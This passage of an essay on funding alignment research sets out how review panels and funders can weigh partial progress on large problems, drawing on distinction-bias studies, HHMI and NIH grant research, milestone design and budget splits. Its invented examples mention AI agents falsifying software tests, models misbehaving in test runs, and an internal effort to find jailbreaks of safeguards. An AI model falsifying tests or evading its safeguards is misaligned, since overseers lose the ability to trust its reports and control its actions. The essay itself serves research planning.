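In the charity experiments, the preference for the higher share weakened when people saw both projects and had to pick one. Toma and Bell found that when officials saw two versions of a programme on the same screen, a 1% increase in impact raised their valuations by 0.59%, compared with 0.33% when they saw one programme at a time. In the parallel experiment with the public, combining this layout with the calculator helped more than either did alone.

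Seeing two versions side by side made the officials good at telling which was better, but they remained poor at judging by how much. One version always had the highest impact, and the other had a tenth, a hundredth or a thousandth of it. Officials clearly rated the weaker version lower, but distinguished much less between the three levels. A side-by-side layout can therefore help a panel rank proposals, but the panel still has to do the calculation.

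Seeing options together can also make small differences look important. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) asked 249 students to imagine they had published a book of poems. Students who compared several sales figures expected to be much happier with 240 buyers (8.54 on a nine-point scale) than with 80 (3.34). Among students who considered only one figure, expected happiness was nearly the same for 240 buyers (7.86) and 80 (7.14).

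In another of their studies, 65% of students chose to recall a failure while eating a large chocolate rather than recall a success while eating a small one. Other students were each given one combination without knowing about the alternative, and those who recalled a success with the small chocolate were much happier. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of the original experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a database of replications, records the overall result as mixed, although the poem-book finding replicated.

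These studies measure happiness, not the value of preventing risk. An author with 240 readers may feel little better than one with 80, but removing 240 units of risk is three times as good as removing 80. Comparing proposals side by side is therefore useful, because it makes reviewers notice amounts. But they may also notice meaningless differences, such as that between the transfer study's 1.1 points and the detector's 0.9, and ignore a larger consideration that nobody has quantified.

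The panel can reduce this danger by deciding in advance how large a difference must be to count. Reviewers then choose a project and say whether the choice was clear or nearly a tie. They should choose even when the projects seem equal, because equal ratings can hide a preference that would decide the grant. They could also imagine that somebody else is making the decision, as Roy-Stang and Davies suggest.

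### Step 6: redrawing the denominators

To see whether the share is driving its ranking, the panel can describe the same projects against different wholes. Here are two ways to describe the detector and the transfer study:

| Proposal | Original description | Redrawn description | Risk removed if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 80% of the 1.5 points from falsified software tests | 10% of the 12 points from all falsified work by AI agents | 1.2 points |
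| Transfer study | 10% of the 18 points from failures to carry over | 60% of the 3 points from such failures in long unsupervised tasks | 1.8 points |

The second description of the transfer study assumes that all of its benefit would come in long unsupervised tasks. Under that assumption, both descriptions of each project are true, and the risk removed stays the same. If reviewers prefer the detector under the original descriptions and the transfer study under the redrawn ones, they are choosing based on the share.

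Reviewers who see both versions may just remember their first answer, so it is better to give each version to a random half of the panel. With only ten reviewers, the result will be weak evidence. Suppose four of five prefer the detector under one description and one of five under the other. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. A funder can get a clearer answer by repeating the check over many rounds and pooling the results.

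Some evidence suggests that redrawing can change professionals' choices. Spohn and colleagues described the effects of their invented programmes in several ways. In the housing version, the usual eviction rate was 6%, with a standard deviation across cities of 3 percentage points, so a fall to 4.5% is a fall of half a standard deviation, 1.5 percentage points or 25%. Across the experiment, participants were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they read the percentage change than when they read either of the other two measures. They may have been responding to the share of the problem removed, or just to a bigger number.

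The check can give a false alarm if reviewers learn something from the new description. Someone who reads that falsified tests are part of a 12-point problem may decide that the detector would also help with the rest. The panel should therefore ask reviewers to estimate the risk removed after reading each version, and see whether the estimates changed. The check can also miss the bias if a high share led the panel to overestimate a project's contribution in the first place. The ranking may then stay the same under every description, because the inflated figure is printed next to each one.

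### Step 7: recording what remains

If the detector succeeds, 0.3 of its 1.5 points will remain. The transfer study would leave 16.2 of its 18 points, and closing the last exit would leave any route that nobody has found. These figures make the detector's problem look almost solved, which could bring back the preference that the other steps were meant to remove. The panel should therefore also write down how much of the whole problem would remain, which is 98.8 points after the detector, 98.2 after the transfer study, and either 95 or 100 after closing the last exit, depending on whether another route exists.

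The record should name the failures that each project would not address and the evidence that would change the panel's estimates. Later panels can then start from the record instead of assuming that a problem is solved because one subproblem is finished. They can also check the old estimates against what happened. If a panel gave twenty projects a 75% chance of success and only eight succeeded, the next panel should lower its figures. Size estimates are harder to check, because nobody observes how much risk a failure accounted for. But if somebody finds a fifth route out of the developer's computers, the panel will know that closing the fourth left at least one open.

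## How funding and review rules can support partial progress on large problems

A panel that compares proposals well may still receive few good proposals on large problems, because researchers' careers depend on finished papers. Funders and employers can change this through rules about how long grants last, what teams must show along the way and how much money to reserve for large problems. These rules can help whether or not anyone shows proportion dominance, but each has a drawback.

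### Longer grants that tolerate early failure

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a way to target particular genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, knowing that his funding would end if he had no strong results in time. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." The work earned him a share of a Nobel Prize in 2007.

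*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009; published in the RAND Journal of Economics in 2011) examines whether more scientists would take such risks if their funders were more forgiving. It compares NIH-funded scientists with investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder. A typical NIH grant paid for one specified project for three to five years, and the money stopped if the NIH did not renew it. HHMI usually appointed people for five years, let them change direction, and kept paying them for two years if it ended their appointment.

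HHMI's first review was also lenient. About 15% of investigators lost their appointments, and the number of papers an investigator had published made no detectable difference to the outcome. At the second review, 28% of the remaining investigators lost theirs, and those who had published more were more likely to stay.

A simple comparison would flatter HHMI, because it appoints people who are already successful. Azoulay and colleagues therefore compared 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from details such as highly cited papers, NIH funding and type of laboratory. After dropping 49 people who had no good match in the other group, they gave each remaining prize winner a weight proportional to

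*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the estimated chance of appointment. A prize winner with a 50% chance therefore counted nine times as much as one with a 10% chance. The preferred estimate compares how much each group's output changed after the appointments, which removes the effect of any fixed difference in talent.

By this estimate, an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, the number among the field's most-cited 5% by 55%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 97%. HHMI investigators also published about a third more "flops", papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. We would expect people who take bigger risks to have both more successes and more failures. The two groups' output began to differ only after four or five years, so a review after three years would have shown no gain.

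The comparison cannot show which of HHMI's rules caused the difference. HHMI investigators had more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists funded by the NIH. The selection committee may also have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the programme would be easy to expand, because it relies on exceptional scientists and on detailed feedback from elite reviewers.

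#### What later studies add

*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined 103,164 NIH grant cycles between 1980 and 2015. It measured risk in four ways, including whether a grant's papers had extreme citation results and whether the scientist had moved away from earlier work. On each measure, the NIH renewed the riskiest tenth of grants 4 to 11 percentage points less often than the safest tenth. Among renewed grants, later patents cited papers from the riskier ones more often, which suggests that the penalty for risk was too high. Some penalty may still be justified, since scientists can be overconfident about their own ideas.

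Longer grants may do little by themselves. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked 4,175 American professors to imagine receiving a grant of random size and length, and to pick the two most important changes it would let them make. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks only if they had tenure. Realistic differences in a grant's size or length shifted the chance of picking any one change by only one or two percentage points. On average, professors would give up about $57,000, or 7% of the grant, for an extra year to spend it. These hypothetical choices suggest that a longer grant can't make up for an insecure job.

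Results from the European Research Council (ERC), which offers long and generous grants for high-risk research, are also mixed. *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025) found that applicants with a history of highly novel work were less likely to win a grant. Winning one led to more novel work, relative to rejected applicants, only among early-career researchers, and part of that gap came from rejected applicants doing less novel work than before. *How Groundbreaking is ERC-Funded Science?* (Ciarli, Visentin and Yildiz) found no gain in novelty among grant winners compared with equally excellent applicants who were rejected.

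The evidence therefore favours HHMI's whole package over longer grants alone. An alignment funder could copy HHMI's lenient first review and its two years of funding after an appointment ends. If 15% of teams lost their funding after a five-year grant, giving those teams two more years of full funding would add about 6% to the expected cost per team. An employer could instead offer job security, which a funder usually cannot.

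Longer grants also leave fewer places for newcomers. A fund that supports 30 teams at a time can start ten new grants a year if each lasts three years, but only about four if each lasts seven. Long grants may suit alignment research less well than they suit biology, because the most important problems in alignment can change within a few years. A three-year grant with a lenient review after one year might be a reasonable compromise, though none of these studies tested it.

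### Milestones for unfinished work

Even lenient reviewers need some evidence to judge. A team that aims to solve 5% of a large problem won't have a finished solution to show, and may not even be able to show progress. Suppose an AI model misbehaves in 40% of test runs. A team that cuts this rate by 80%, to 8%, needs about 24 runs with its method and 24 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A team that cuts it by 5%, to 38%, needs about 9,300 of each for the same chance. A funder that demands a clear result from a small test will therefore favour projects that solve a large share of their problem, even if none of its reviewers is biased.

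Funders can pay for larger tests, or the team can predict where the improvement will be concentrated and test there. If a method halves misconduct in a tenth of situations and does nothing elsewhere, the overall reduction is 5%, assuming misconduct is equally common everywhere. Within that tenth, about 80 runs of each version would be enough to detect the halving. The team has to name the situations before the test, and the funder should still record the result as a 5% reduction overall.

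One of Anthropic's safety goals is an example of a well-specified target. In February 2026 the company set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) in its defences against chemical and biological weapons misuse. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the method had to match or beat what the hundreds of participants in the company's bug bounty programme could find together. The goal had a baseline, a way to assess the result, a deadline of January 2027 and a statement that Anthropic was moderately confident of success. Anthropic completed it in October 2026.

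That was a goal the company could finish. For partial progress, a milestone should also state what the team will do if the result is disappointing. The transfer study, the invented project that looks for training methods whose good effects carry over to new situations, could offer this one:

> By month 12, we will train two copies of a model, one with our method and one without. Another team will test each copy 2,500 times, across ten kinds of situation that we have not seen. If any reduction in misconduct is small enough to be due to chance, we will stop work on this method and publish the results.

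If the runs are independent, this test would usually detect a fall from 40% to 36%, a tenth of the misconduct. The team meets the milestone by running the test properly, whatever the result, so the funder can tolerate failure and still learn something. Here is an empty milestone for the same project:

> By month 12, we will have run initial experiments, deepened our understanding of how training carries over, and submitted a paper.

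The team could meet this requirement whatever the experiments found, and nobody would have to change their plans. It also rewards finishing a paper, an incentive the funder was trying to weaken.

Good milestones take money and time. The transfer study requires paying a second team, and a fixed test can commit researchers to a question that stops being interesting after three months. A funder can let teams replace a milestone if they explain why before they see the result.

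### A fixed split between completable and large problems

An organisation can reserve a fixed part of its budget for large problems, because these projects can easily lose funding if they have to compete every few months with work that will finish sooner. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that the company moved the deadline for the first phase of its "Moonshot R&D" projects from May to September 2026 to free resources for speeding up another safety goal. Anthropic expected greater safety benefits from that goal, though it did not expect to complete it within the next few months either.

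The decision may well have been right, and a fixed split would have made it harder, which is the rule's main drawback. A split also gives teams a reason to relabel their work, so somebody outside the team should decide which category a project belongs to. A project could be defined as completable if it would solve at least half of its stated problem by the end of the grant. The funder should write that problem statement, because a team could otherwise change category by making the stated problem larger or smaller.

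No published formula gives the right split, but an organisation can start with a guess and correct it once a year. The useful comparison is between the next projects that each side would fund if it had more money. In this invented example, an organisation spends 70% of its budget on completable problems and 30% on large ones:

| Kind of problem | Funded projects, average points of risk removed per $1 million | Best rejected project, points per $1 million |
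|---|---|---|
| Completable | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Large | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The organisation should move money towards large problems, because an extra $1 million would remove 1.0 points there and only 0.6 points on completable problems, even though completable problems look better on average. It should move only a little at a time, perhaps 5% of the budget a year, because these estimates are rough and research teams take time to build. If neither kind of problem has a good project left, the organisation should keep the money for the following year instead of filling a quota.

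### What alignment funders ask for

Published criteria show applicants what a funder will reward. In its 2025 round, the Alignment Project judged first-stage applications on whether they were relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team was likely to deliver. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* includes this among the suggested questions for a 500-word problem statement: "Why is this problem important and relevant to our Research Priorities?"

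The guidance on feasibility is more detailed. A proposal should have "clearly defined objectives, methodology, and expected outcomes", "a realistic approach to achieving its goals within the proposed timeline and budget", and "clear, tangible outputs". Applicants did not have to estimate how much of the total risk their problem accounts for, or how much of it they would remove.

These criteria allow partial progress, since the expected outcome could be a 5% reduction in a large problem. UK AISI also wanted proposals to go beyond incremental improvements to existing work, which should discourage some easy projects. But applicants with small, neat problems can answer the questions about feasibility and outputs more easily, and the question about importance has no scale that would give a large problem a higher score.

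The first stage matters because it decided most outcomes. UK AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grantees, so over nine in ten rejections came before anyone wrote a full proposal. Shortlisted applicants then worked with AISI staff to sharpen their theory of change, an explanation of how their project would lead to the intended benefit. An independent panel made the final assessment, and each funder in the coalition could apply its own criteria, so size may have counted for more at that stage.

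UK AISI pays funded teams monthly in arrears if they report on their milestones, and checks at the end whether they have achieved all the agreed outcomes. This arrangement could support partial progress if the agreed outcome is a well-run test, but if the outcome is a successful method, it will push teams to promise only what they are sure they can finish.

Other funders decide which areas are important before anyone applies. The Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* accepts proposals in only four areas, including security technologies and safe interactions between multiple AI systems. Proposals that fit an area but not the kinds of work listed for it must meet a significantly higher standard. This spares reviewers from judging the size of every problem. However, it works only if the funder chose the right areas, and a small problem inside an area still counts as important.

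A funder could easily ask applicants how much of the whole problem would remain if their project succeeded. Applicants will tend to exaggerate, so the funder should compare their answers with its own estimates of problem size. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* web page says the fund is closed to applications and unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, but that the institute expects to offer further academic grants.

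### Why not work out the right allocation directly?

Someone could object that these measures counter a bias that nobody has shown alignment researchers to have, and that it would be better to work out where the money should go. Members of the effective altruism movement, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, have had a similar argument. In *Interesting vs. Important Work*, Davidmanheim (2022) argued that the movement was on course to do too much theoretical work because people find it interesting, and that such work should have less status.

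In the comments, Yonatan Cale replied that correcting for a bias is a worse method than finding the unbiased answer, because people can think of biases in many directions. Someone could equally argue, he said, that researchers avoid AI safety because it sounds weird to their families, and use that to push more of them into the field. Another commenter, Emrik, compared the correction to balancing a limp in one leg by limping with the other. John Halstead added that roughly one person in the movement was working full-time on infinite ethics, one of the topics supposedly getting too much attention.

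The objection is right about bonus points. If reviewers are already unbiased and a panel adds 20% to the score of every large-problem project, a project worth 0.9 points will beat one worth 1.0 that gets no bonus. A funder should not use such a bonus, or set a split, only because it suspects a bias.

People may not follow the right allocation even after it has been worked out, especially if they need a finished paper to get their next job. Lenient reviews and informative milestones address that problem, and the yearly review of the split is an attempt to find the right allocation. A funder also has to check that a high share has not influenced the estimates it relies on. Davidmanheim made a similar point to Cale, that it is reasonable to ask which biases are relevant, whether they matter and what to do about them.

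### The danger of overcorrecting

A funder that rewards ambition may also attract people to grand problems on which nobody can learn anything. Davidmanheim warns in the essay that someone doing nothing can easily pass for someone doing work that takes many years to pay off. Linch, a commenter, suspected that this might fully explain the appeal of abstract work. Everyone can see when a concrete project fails, but it is hard to tell whether or when a theoretical one has. People who fear failing in public may therefore choose theory even when a concrete project would do more good.

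Some participants in the discussion disagreed about the direction of these incentives. One researcher, kokotajlod, said he had gained status and visibility by moving from the theoretical foundations of AI agents to forecasting. Michael Dickens observed that people with quick results have something to show. The direction of the incentives may differ between organisations, which is another reason not to apply the same correction everywhere.

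A funder can tolerate failure and still expect projects to produce information. HHMI's second review was much more sensitive to results than its first, and an alignment funder could likewise end a project that produces no result in two review periods that could have changed the project's plans. Linch also suggested celebrating visible failures more, so that people are less afraid of concrete work. A funder could do this by counting a negative result from well-run work in a team's favour when the team next applies.

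*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues for a similar discipline, based on the proxy tasks that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has adopted. But a strict demand for measurable results would also end some good projects. Emrik argued that work far from what researchers can currently do will almost always look vague and fail to produce concrete results. A theorist could offer a different milestone, such as a precise conjecture and a list of cases that would refute it. For work that cannot meet even that standard, a funder could set aside a small part of the large-problem budget and, as HHMI does, choose people by their past research.
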